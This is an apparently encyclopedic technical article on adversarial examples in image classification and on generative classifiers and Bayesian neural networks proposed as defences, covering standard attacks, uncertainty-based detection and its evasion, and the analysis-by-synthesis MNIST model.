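# Generative and Bayesian classifiers as defences against adversarial examples

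## Generative classifiers, Bayesian neural networks and how robustness is measured

Generative classifiers and Bayesian neural networks are machine-learning models that researchers have proposed, mostly since 2017, as defences against adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. A generative classifier models what the images in each class look like and picks the class that best accounts for the input. A Bayesian neural network averages the predictions from many plausible settings of its weights. Researchers hoped that both would resist adversarial examples by design, without being trained on them. Several claims of robustness failed under stronger attacks, so how robustness is measured matters as much as the models themselves.

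### Perturbation budgets and metrics

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image x that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r a different, chosen label. They found a change that was hard to see for every image they tried in every network they studied. Random noise did far less damage. On MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but left half of them correctly classified, while adversarial changes of about 0.06 on the same scale reduced accuracy to zero.

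Papers on image classifiers usually measure the size of an adversarial change with a norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the usual ones. L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, L2 is the Euclidean length of the change, and L0 is the number of pixels that differ. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in the chosen norm. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common L∞ budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 0.031, or about 8 of the 256 brightness levels, on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm matches human judgements of similarity perfectly.

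Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the perturbation budget ε. Evaluators should choose the strongest attack separately for each image, because different attacks succeed on different images. Robust accuracy depends on the choice of ε, which can change how models rank. In *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST* (2018), Schott, Rauber and colleagues showed that an L∞ threshold of 0.3 favoured an older defence over one of their models, and that a threshold of 0.35 would have reversed the order. They therefore also reported the median adversarial distance, the perturbation size at which the model misclassifies half the test inputs. An input that the model gets wrong without any attack counts as distance zero, and an input on which every attack fails counts as infinity.

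Robustness in one norm is little evidence of robustness in the others. The older defence in that comparison, a network trained against L∞ attacks, could be made to misclassify half its test images by changing only 4 pixels in each, compared with 9 for an undefended network.

### The standard attacks

An attacker with full access to the model (the white-box setting) can use its gradients. Training lowers a loss function by adjusting the weights, and the same calculus shows which way to move each pixel to raise the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, did this in a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

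x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every pixel by ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss. "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that this simple step works because networks behave almost linearly. If a linear unit has n inputs and weights of average size m, moving every input by ε in the right direction shifts the output by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixels, while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the FGSM images.

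Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step at a smaller size α and pulls the image back inside the budget each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)))

where Π is the projection back into the allowed region. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

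FGSM and PGD try to maximise the classifier's loss within a fixed perturbation budget, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. Its L2 form minimises ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f reaches its minimum once a wrong class has the highest logit, and a search over the constant c finds the smallest perturbation that succeeds. Logits are the classifier's raw outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), a paper on an unrelated defence, using logits lets the attack get past defensive distillation, a technique that had defeated earlier attacks.

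Some attacks need no gradients. The Boundary Attack, introduced by Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, uses only the model's final label. It starts from an image the model already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves along the border between right and wrong answers. Each step combines a small random move with a nudge towards the original image, and the attack keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. On VGG-19, a standard network for the large ImageNet photograph collection, its median squared distance per pixel value was 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, compared with 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the Carlini-Wagner attack, though the gradient-based DeepFool did better than both. The Boundary Attack needs many queries, and *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) lists successors that need significantly fewer.

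A transfer attack also does not use the target's gradients. The attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target. This can work because networks with different designs and training images often make the same mistakes, as Szegedy and colleagues had found.

Randomised models need one more tool. If a classifier draws random numbers each time it runs, the gradient from a single run points partly in an accidental direction. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks the average behaviour instead, using the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

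∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))]

Here t is the random operation, and the attacker estimates the right-hand side from a few draws. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) applied this idea to a defence that switches off neurons at random. With ten draws per step and a fix for a numerical instability, they reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at ε = 0.031.

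### Gradient masking and the adversarial-training yardstick

A successful attack puts an upper bound on a model's robustness, but a failed one may show only that the attack was weak. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's later attacks succeeded on 100% of images.

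The most common reason for such reversals is gradient masking, in which the model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples even though they exist. Athalye and colleagues found that this can happen when an operation has no proper derivative, when randomness scrambles the gradient, or when a very deep chain of computation makes the gradient vanish or explode. They also listed signs that something is wrong: a one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one, an attack without access to the model succeeds more often than one with full access, or random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that gradient methods missed. A larger budget should also raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should raise it to 100%.

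One defence that Athalye and colleagues examined, which re-encoded pixel values as strings of zeros and ones, showed the second symptom. Its developers reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own white-box attack, yet images built on a different model had cut accuracy to 67%. Athalye and colleagues cut it to 30% with an attack that worked around the broken gradients. They found that seven of nine defences from a single 2018 conference relied on masking, and they defeated six of these completely and one in part. They therefore demanded that anyone proposing a defence test it with an adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of that defence. A single working attack refutes a claim of robustness, which no number of failed attacks can prove.

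Adversarial training came through the same examination. It trains the network on adversarial examples generated along the way, which Mądry and colleagues wrote as a nested problem:

min over θ of E[ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part is an attack, for which they used PGD, and the outer part is ordinary training of the weights θ on the resulting adversarial examples. In 2017 this gave them over 89% robust accuracy on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues could not refute those claims, and in 2018 Schott and colleagues described the method as the only defence that the field considered effective. It became the standard of comparison for later defences, including the generative and Bayesian ones.

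### Classifying with Bayes' rule

An ordinary neural network is a discriminative classifier. It models p(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x, and contains no estimate of how probable the input itself is. A generative classifier models p(x|y), the distribution of inputs within each class, and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x)

The denominator is the same for every class, so the comparison rests on p(x|y) and on how common each class is.

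If two classes are equally common and an image has a log-likelihood of −3,000 nats under the first and −3,010 under the second (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm), the probability of the first class is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹⁰), about 99.995%. Only the gap matters, so values of −30,000 and −30,010 would give the same probability. Researchers usually grade generative models in bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of pixel values. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a gap of ten nats is about 0.005 bits per dimension. A model can therefore improve a great deal on that scale without separating the classes any better. An attacker only has to close a gap of 10 nats in a total of 3,000, which doesn't require making the image look improbable overall.

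Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) point out in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* that the values log p(x, y) play the same role as logits in an ordinary network, so existing attacks can be run on a generative classifier unchanged. Their model and many others cannot compute p(x|y) exactly and rely on approximations, often the evidence lower bound (ELBO), a computable quantity that never exceeds the log-likelihood. Analysis by synthesis, the MNIST model of Schott and colleagues, is a classifier of this type with a separate generative model for each digit.

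### Averaging over weights

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) applies Bayes' rule to something else, the network's weights. Ordinary training ends with one setting of the weights θ. The Bayesian approach starts from a prior distribution p(θ), often a broad Gaussian, and uses the training data D to turn it into a posterior:

p(θ|D) ∝ p(D|θ) p(θ)

Settings that fit the data well get more weight, and many quite different settings may fit it about equally well. To classify an input, the BNN averages the class probabilities over networks drawn from the posterior. The result is the posterior predictive mean:

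p(y|x, D) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ p(y|x, θₖ), with each θₖ drawn from p(θ|D)

If three sampled networks give probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10 for the same class, the mean is 0.65, and their disagreement is a sign of uncertainty.

Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network with thousands or millions of weights, so every practical BNN is an approximation. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is the negative log posterior. It gives the particle a random push, follows the motion using gradients, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the samples follow the true posterior in the long run. Classical HMC needs the gradient over the whole training set at every step, which makes it very slow. Variational inference needs far less computation. It takes a simple family of distributions, commonly an independent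 Gaussian for each weight, and fits it as closely as possible to the posterior. This ignores how weights depend on one another and usually understates the uncertainty. Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout switches off units at random during training, and Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on at test time and averages several passes, which amounts to a rough form of variational inference. Li and colleagues built the BNN in their comparison this way, with a dropout rate of 0.3 and ten samples. A robustness figure for a BNN therefore applies to one approximation, and because the samples are random, the attacker should average gradients over them, as in EOT.

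The word "Bayesian" is confusing in this literature because it has two meanings. Schott and colleagues call their model a "Bayesian classifier" and Li and colleagues call theirs "deep Bayes" because both models apply Bayes' rule over classes, but each has a single fixed set of weights. A Bayesian neural network is normally a discriminative classifier with a distribution over weights. "Posterior" and "variational inference" are also ambiguous, since in many generative classifiers they refer to hidden variables that describe an image, not to the weights.

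### The off-manifold conjecture, and purification

Natural images occupy a thin region, or manifold, of the space of all possible pixel arrays. The off-manifold conjecture is that adversarial examples lie away from that region. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested a similar idea when they described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would rarely hit.

If the conjecture is true, both model classes look promising. A generative classifier assigns an off-manifold input a low likelihood, so it can reject the input or at least compare it with what each class looks like. In a BNN, the sampled networks all fit the training data, so they agree near it, but they need not agree elsewhere. An off-manifold input should therefore produce disagreement and low confidence.

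Goodfellow and colleagues had tested rough versions of both ideas on MNIST in 2014, using FGSM at ε = 0.25. A generative model called the MP-DBM, which had an error of 0.88% on clean digits, misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial ones. An ensemble of twelve networks, which is model averaging without a proper posterior, misclassified 91.1%. They acknowledged that another form of generative training might still help. A shallow network whose units respond only near particular points in the input space did better. It misclassified 55.4% of the adversarial digits, with an average confidence of 1.2% on its mistakes, but it was too limited to classify well.

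Some defences use generative models for purification, which changes the input before an ordinary discriminative classifier sees it. PixelDefend replaces the input with the most probable image within a small distance of it, according to a generative model. Defense-GAN replaces it with the nearest image that a generative adversarial network can produce. A generative classifier instead uses its own likelihoods to make the decision. Schott and colleagues see this difference as important because the classifier behind a purifier is as vulnerable as it was before, and many adversarial images already look like normal data, which leaves the purifier little to remove.

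Athalye and colleagues attacked both PixelDefend and Defense-GAN. PixelDefend's developers had reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 and thought an attack through the cleaning step impractical because its gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues ran the cleaning step as usual on the forward pass but replaced it with a simple differentiable function when computing gradients, which cut accuracy to 9%. The same method succeeded only 45% of the time against Defense-GAN on MNIST. But they also found that Defense-GAN's generator could produce adversarial examples, which a perfect purifier would leave unchanged. This finding counts against the off-manifold conjecture as well as Defense-GAN. Diffusion models, a later kind of image generator, have since been used both as purifiers and as generative classifiers.

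## 2017–2018: Using Bayesian uncertainty to detect adversarial examples

An early use of the off-manifold conjecture was to detect adversarial examples. A system can measure how much networks drawn from a posterior disagree about an input and refuse to classify it when they disagree too much. An adversarial image still fools the network, but the system doesn't act on the wrong label. A detector that rejects every unfamiliar image also rejects valid ones, so a detection rate is hard to interpret without the false positive rate, the share of normal images rejected by mistake.

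### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

A classifier can be unsure of an input for two reasons. The image may be ambiguous, like a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7, and then more training data would not help. This is aleatoric uncertainty, or data uncertainty. Alternatively, the training data near the input may be too sparse to settle the answer, which is epistemic uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty should mark an input as unfamiliar, so a detector needs to separate the two. The usual method splits the entropy of the posterior predictive mean:

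H[p(y|x, D)] = E[ H[p(y|x, θ)] ] + I(y; θ | x, D)

Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. The expectation on the right is over networks θ drawn from the posterior, so E[H] is the average entropy of the individual networks and measures data uncertainty. The remaining term is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which is how much knowing the true label of x would reduce uncertainty about the weights. It measures epistemic uncertainty, and in practice researchers compute it by subtraction.

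Suppose four sampled networks each give a probability that an image shows a cat rather than a dog. The uncertainty, in bits, splits as follows.

| Probability of "cat" from the four networks | Total entropy | Average entropy of each network | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

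The mean prediction is 0.5 in both of the top rows, but in one the networks disagree, while in the other they agree that the image is ambiguous. An attacker wants the result in the bottom row. If the image shows a dog and every sampled network is sure of "cat", the total entropy and the mutual information are both low, so neither helps detect the error.

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, describes this split as standard for detecting inputs unlike the training data, and *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) traces it to work by David MacKay in 1992.

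### Two dropout detectors

In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, Li and Gal (2017) mainly tried to improve Monte Carlo dropout. Variational inference understates uncertainty because it does not penalise an approximation for missing regions where the true posterior has probability. Li and Gal replaced its objective with a family of objectives indexed by α, where α = 0 recovers ordinary variational inference and larger values favour covering more of the posterior. They then used adversarial images to test the resulting uncertainty estimates.

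Their networks had three hidden layers of 1,000 units and classified MNIST digits, averaging ten dropout passes at test time. A one-step FGSM attack with step sizes up to 0.5 lowered the dropout networks' accuracy less than that of an ordinary network of the same shape, and α = 1 did best. The ordinary network was confidently wrong about a digit that still looked like a 7, while the dropout networks' predictive entropy rose with the step size. An iterative attack that pushed other digits towards the label 0 gave a similar result. By the time the dropout networks were confident that an image was a 0, it looked close to a 0.

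Li and Gal published curves and sample images but no detection rate. They measured total entropy, which does not separate epistemic uncertainty from ambiguity. They also warned that minimum-perturbation attacks could keep images near the data.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector that combines two scores with logistic regression. The uncertainty score is the variance of a dropout network's outputs over 50 passes of the same image. Like mutual information, it is zero when all the passes agree. The density score measures how close the image is to training images of the predicted class, using the activations of the network's last hidden layer. They expected density to catch adversarial images far from the predicted class, and uncertainty to catch some of those near it.

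Feinman and colleagues tested their detector on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and attacked only images that the networks had classified correctly. The attacks were FGSM, its iterated version (the basic iterative method), the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, and JSMA, which changes a few influential pixels. The detector had to separate adversarial images from a mixture of clean images and images with random noise of the same size as the adversarial changes. They reported the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. Over all attacks, the AUC was 92.6% on MNIST, 85.5% on CIFAR-10 and 90.2% on SVHN. The lowest AUC for a single attack was 72.2%, for FGSM on CIFAR-10.

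The basic iterative method defeated the uncertainty score when it continued well past the first misclassification. Uncertainty then rose above that of the original image for only 4.0% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 83.4% when the attack stopped at the first misclassification. The further an image moved into the wrong class, the more the dropout passes agreed on the wrong answer. The density score still fell for 98.8% of the images from the longer attack, so the combined detector kept working. But none of the attacks was designed to avoid detection, and the logistic regression was trained on examples from the same four kinds of attack.

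### How Carlini and Wagner evaded them

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detection methods, including both of Feinman's scores. They first used their L2 attack unchanged, as an attacker unaware of the detector would, and then designed adaptive attacks.

On CIFAR-10 the density score failed before any adaptation, because 80% of the adversarial images had a higher density than the originals. On MNIST it did detect the unadapted attack. Carlini and Wagner therefore added a penalty to the attacker's loss:

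max(−log KDE(x′) − τ, 0)

where KDE is the density score and τ is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The penalty disappears once the adversarial image looks at least as typical of its false class as half the training set. The attack evaded the detector, but the average L2 distortion rose from 2.05 on an undefended network to 3.81, large enough for people to begin to notice.

The uncertainty score was harder to beat. On MNIST, it caught 96% of FGSM and JSMA images with under 1% false positives, and 75% of Carlini-Wagner images. On CIFAR-10, it caught 95% of Carlini-Wagner images. At first, it also caught 60% of the images from an adaptive attack that treated "detected" as an eleventh class. Carlini and Wagner traced the attack's failure to a numerical problem. The uncertainty score depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, while the rest of the loss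 uses logits, so no single constant could balance the two terms.

They solved it by ignoring the uncertainty score altogether. They drew K networks with different fixed dropout patterns and minimised the sum of their losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′), for j = 1, …, K

where ℓⱼ is small when network j gives the attacker's chosen label. If every sampled network gives that label, the variance collapses and the detector has nothing to measure. This is the bottom row of the table above, reached by the same averaging over random draws that EOT uses. The attack succeeded 98% of the time. Average distortion rose to 3.68 on MNIST, about 80% above the undefended network. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which people still could not see.

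The uncertainty score therefore made attacks harder but did not prevent them, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledged. They considered it the only one of the ten defences they had not completely broken, and randomisation the most promising direction for further work. The score helped because the attacker had to find images that fool many networks at once, which is about as hard as a transfer attack. This is a limited obstacle, since images built on a substitute MNIST model fooled a separately trained one 90% of the time, and 98% at a distortion of 4.23.

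### Gal and Smith's sufficient conditions

A defender could reply that dropout is a crude approximation and that a better posterior would leave no such images. Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, proved a theorem to this effect. They counted an input as adversarial only if the model classifies it with high confidence and it either lies far from the data or comes from a small perturbation that changes a confident label. An input misclassified with 60% confidence does not count, so the theorem is about detection rather than correct classification.

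The theorem has two conditions:

- **Invariance.** The network must respond identically to every transformation that leaves the true label unchanged, and it must give probability 1 to the correct label of every training image.
- **Uncertainty away from the data.** The mutual information must exceed a fixed threshold everywhere except in small regions around the training images and their transformed copies.

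In the proof for two classes, a prediction is confident if its probability is above 1 − ε or below ε, where ε is a confidence threshold (0.1, for example), not the perturbation budget. The network's output changes continuously with the input and equals 0 or 1 at each training image, so each training image has a ball around it in which the prediction stays confident and keeps the same label. Outside all the balls, the uncertainty condition requires the mutual information to exceed H(ε), which is about 0.47 bits for ε = 0.1. Total entropy is at least as large as mutual information, so it also exceeds H(ε), and the probability must lie between 0.1 and 0.9. Every input is therefore either inside a ball, where the label is right, or outside, where the model is unsure.

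The invariance condition rules out models that are confident only in tiny balls around their training images. Such a model would be safe from adversarial examples but useless, since it would reject nearly all new images. Gal and Smith illustrated the condition with a data set from *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in which the two classes are concentric spheres. A rotation-invariant network needs only one training point from each sphere to cover both.

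Gal and Smith said that they had not proved that such a network exists, and nobody can check whether a real one qualifies. Checking the invariance condition would require a list of every change to an image that preserves its class, which they acknowledged is very difficult to define for real data. They relied on low test error as indirect evidence. Checking the uncertainty condition would require bounding the mutual information at every point of a space with 784 dimensions for MNIST or 3,072 for CIFAR-10, under a posterior that nobody can compute exactly. Testing individual points can reveal violations but cannot rule them out. The uncertainty condition also assumes much of what the theorem concludes, since it requires low confidence wherever a confident mistake could occur.

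They tested whether good inference comes close to the theoretical ideal. They trained an image generator on MNIST digits, kept the classes 0, 1 and 4, and produced 5,000 images whose true probability density they could calculate. On these images, the mutual information from a Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) network was high where the density was low, as the theory requires. They then ran a strong iterative attack that drew a new network from the posterior for each gradient.

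| L∞ budget | Network | Labels changed by the attack | Labels changed by random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | HMC | 14% | 10% |
| 0.1 | Ordinary | 52% | 3% |
| 0.2 | HMC | 32% | 23% |
| 0.2 | Ordinary | 97% | 3% |

The attack did little better than random noise against the HMC network, and the network's entropy also rose. But random noise changed that network's labels far more often than the ordinary network's, and the images came from a generator with only two underlying variables. A stronger attack was also available, because this one computed each gradient from a single network, whereas EOT averages over many.

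Dropout did worse than HMC on real MNIST digits, where Gal and Smith found "holes", regions far from the data in which dropout uncertainty was close to zero but HMC uncertainty was not. They used the holes to generate meaningless images that a dropout network classified with over 90% confidence, and 76% of attempts succeeded, though from only 15 images. Combining several dropout networks filled some of the holes. On photographs of cats and dogs, five networks together detected adversarial images with an AUC of 0.77, compared with 0.63 for one. That test followed the set-up of Smith and Gal's companion paper, *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018). Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, later reported conceptual and experimental errors in earlier work that had claimed BNNs were inherently robust.

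### Better inference on the concentric spheres

Bekasov and Murray (2018), in *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres*, chose a problem simple enough to compare inference methods properly. They used 1,000 training points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with no label noise, so all the uncertainty is epistemic. Their model, a logistic regression on the squared coordinates, can represent the correct boundary. The attack could move any distance along a sphere's surface to find the point with the highest predicted probability of the wrong class. They also tested these points on a fresh set of samples, to check whether the attack had exploited one particular set.

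| Method | Average confidence in the right class, normal points | Highest wrong-class probability found | Same points, fresh samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best weights | 1.000 | 0.999 | – |
| Bootstrap ensemble | 1.000 | 0.961 | 0.957 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.501 | 0.499 | – |
| Variational inference | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.516 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo | 0.976 | 0.558 | 0.205 |
| Markov chain Monte Carlo, symmetry-aware prior | 1.000 | 0.341 | 0.301 |

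A single model with no measurable error on 100,000 test points could still give a wrong answer with near-certainty. Averaging 1,000 models trained on resampled data (the bootstrap) barely helped. The Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the best weights, gave uncertain predictions everywhere, so it was useless as a detector. Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes HMC, kept high confidence on normal points and reduced the worst-case confidence in a wrong answer to 0.558. The worst-case point was still misclassified, and Bekasov and Murray stressed that detecting an adversarial point does not correct its classification.

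Among the methods that stayed confident on normal points, only sampling with a prior that favoured similar weights in every direction kept the worst-case probability of the wrong class below one half, so the attack found no point that the model misclassified. This supports Gal and Smith's emphasis on invariance, but Bekasov and Murray chose the prior because they already knew the correct boundary was a sphere. They expected the choice of prior to matter even more in deep networks on realistic problems, where the symmetries are unknown.

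### Attacking confidence and uncertainty together

Gaussian processes are another way to avoid the limits of dropout. They put a probability distribution directly over functions instead of over weights, and very wide BNNs with one hidden layer behave like them. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017) reported in *How Wrong Am I?* that even untuned uncertainty thresholds on Gaussian processes rejected adversarial examples in many settings.

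A year later some of the same researchers built an attack aimed at the uncertainty itself. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, looked for the smallest L2 change δ that satisfies two constraints:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The attack requires the classifier to be confidently wrong on the adversarial input and no more uncertain than on the original. It targeted Gaussian-process classifiers because a BNN's uncertainty changes too abruptly for this kind of optimisation. The tasks were small, each with two classes and 750 training samples, and used spam filtering data, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The attack always succeeded, though the classifier's confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. The uncertainty constraint barely increased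 the perturbation needed. On the task of telling 3 from 8, the average perturbation was 0.029 without the constraint and 0.030 with it.

Grosse and colleagues then gave the same images to a BNN that the attack had not used. It misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty, the reverse of its behaviour on normal images. Images made by attacking an ordinary network with the Carlini-Wagner method fooled the BNN less often, and its uncertainty was generally high when they did. The two Bayesian models had evidently learned similar patterns of confidence and uncertainty, so an attacker could use one to prepare images for the other. Grosse and colleagues concluded that measures of confidence and uncertainty cannot serve as a defence.

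## 2018: The analysis-by-synthesis model on MNIST

In 2018, Schott and colleagues built the analysis-by-synthesis model (ABS), a generative classifier that aims to label altered images correctly, whereas the Bayesian detectors could at best refuse to label suspicious ones. ABS has a generative model for each of the ten MNIST digits. It searches for the closest copy of the input that each model can produce, then picks the digit whose copy fits best.

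Schott and colleagues argued that MNIST was still unsolved, although many researchers thought it too easy. They would call it solved only when a model reached 99% accuracy and its adversarial examples looked to people as if they could belong to either class. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network did not meet the second condition, because the changes that fooled it were visible but made little sense as parts of a digit. It also gave confident labels to images that looked like noise.

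### How ABS classifies an image

The generative model for each digit is a variational autoencoder (VAE), a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short code z, here eight numbers, and the decoder turns a code back into an image G(z). Training raises the ELBO of the training images:

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x|z)] − KL[q(z|x) ‖ p(z)]

Here q(z|x) is the distribution over codes that the encoder gives for image x, and the expectation is over codes drawn from it. The first term rewards accurate copies. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalises codes that are unusual under the prior p(z), a standard normal distribution. Schott and colleagues trained ten VAEs, each on the images of a single digit, so the decoder of the VAE for 3, for example, can produce little except shapes like a 3.

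At test time the encoder would be a weak point, because it is itself a neural network that a small change to the image could mislead. ABS therefore uses the encoder only in training. To classify an image, it searches directly for the best code in each VAE, which gives each class c the score

s_c(x) = max over z of [ −‖G_c(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − ½‖z‖² ] + constant

where G_c is the decoder for class c and σ is the amount of pixel noise that the model assumes. The first term is the log-likelihood of the image given the code, and ½‖z‖² is what the KL term comes to, apart from a constant, when the width of the code distribution is fixed.

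ABS first tries 8,000 random codes in each of its ten VAEs, then improves the best code in each with 50 steps of gradient descent. The random stage makes the descent unlikely to end in a poor local optimum, and it is practical because a code has only eight numbers. Even so, classifying one image takes 80,000 trial codes and 500 gradient steps.

The scores become probabilities through a modified softmax:

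p(y|x) = (e^(α·s_y) + η) / Σ_c (e^(α·s_c) + η)

The scale α is 440 and the offset η is 0.000039. An ordinary softmax can assign near-certainty to the least bad digit even when every digit fits the image poorly. The offset prevents this by adding the same η to every class's exponential term, which changes the confidence but never the chosen digit. When the other nine exponential terms are negligible and the leading term is 80 times η, the leading class gets (80 + 1) / (80 + 10) = 0.9, the median confidence on clean images that Schott and colleagues tuned η to produce. If the leading term is only a tenth of η, its class gets 1.1 / 10.1, or about 0.11, barely above the 0.10 of a uniform guess.

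To test this, Schott and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted the image to raise the probability of a chosen label to 0.9. An ordinary network and Mądry and colleagues' network both reached that confidence on unrecognisable images, whereas ABS gave no confident predictions that far from the data. Adding the same offset to ordinary networks did not help, so the improvement depends on the likelihoods as well as the offset.

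Binary ABS uses the same trained weights, but it first sets every pixel below 0.5 to 0 and every other pixel to 1, which loses little on MNIST because most pixels are already almost black or white. It also multiplies each class's score by its own constant, between 0.96 and 1.06, which Schott and colleagues chose to improve accuracy.

### The L2 certificate

The scores depend on distances between images, so a small change to the input can change them only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this to estimate, for each image, an L2 radius within which no change can alter the predicted label.

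Let x be an image of class y that ABS classifies correctly. Let z_y be the best code for x in class y, and let r_y be the distance from x to its reconstruction G_y(z_y). For a wrong class c, let d_c be the distance from x to the nearest image that the decoder for c can produce. The attacker adds a perturbation δ of length ε.

After the change, the right class can still use its old code. The distance to the old copy has grown by at most ε, so, leaving out the shared constant,

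s_y(x + δ) ≥ −(r_y + ε)² / 2σ² − ½‖z_y‖²

Every image that the wrong class can produce is still at least d_c − ε away, and its code penalty cannot be less than zero:

s_c(x + δ) ≤ −(d_c − ε)² / 2σ²

The label is safe as long as the lower bound on the right class exceeds the upper bound on the wrong one. Setting the two equal makes the ε² terms cancel and leaves

ε = (d_c² − r_y² − σ²‖z_y‖²) / (2(d_c + r_y))

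The certified radius is the smallest such value over all the wrong classes, or zero if that value is negative.

Without the code penalty, the formula reduces to (d_c − r_y) / 2, half the gap between the two distances. With d_c = 4 and r_y = 1.6, the radius is 1.2. An attacker who moves the image by 1.2 can at best make the two distances tie at 2.8. The code penalty shrinks this radius. A typical code of eight numbers has a squared length of about 8, so if σ² were 0.5, the radius would be (16 − 2.56 − 4) / 11.2, or about 0.84.

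The formula in the preprint differs from this derivation. It has d_c in the numerator instead of d_c², subtracts a KL term that should be added, and omits a factor of 2σ². The preprint's L∞ derivation also wrongly adds a positive amount to the correct class's score, which should fall in the worst case. The reported radii are sound only if these errors are misprints that did not affect the computation.

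The certified radius is also valid only if d_c is the true minimum distance, and the search can miss the nearest wrong-class image and report a distance that is too large. Schott and colleagues considered their estimate very tight because they search a smooth space of only eight dimensions and start from thousands of random points, but this does not prove that the search finds the minimum.

The mean certified L2 radius over the MNIST test set was 0.690 for ABS and 0.601 for Binary ABS. An earlier method had reached 0.48 at a similar accuracy. For L∞, where the equations have no closed-form solution and require a numerical search, the median certified radius was 0.06.

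### The attacks

Schott and colleagues ran many attacks on every model and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image. Some attacks, including the Boundary Attack and simple random noise, used only the model's final label. Others transferred adversarial images from a substitute network. Gradient-based attacks included FGSM, PGD with and without momentum, and DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary and steps towards it.

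They wrote a new L0 attack, the Pointwise Attack. It turns random pixels black or white until the model misclassifies the image. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time, keeping each restoration if the image stays misclassified, until it cannot restore any more. They ran it ten times on each image.

ABS computes its score by a search, so its gradient is not readily available. For the gradient-based attacks on ABS, Schott and colleagues estimated the gradient numerically, by changing one pixel at a time and measuring the effect on the output. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so each estimate takes hundreds of classifications, each with its own search. Schott and colleagues acknowledged that the lack of a readily available gradient might give ABS an unfair advantage.

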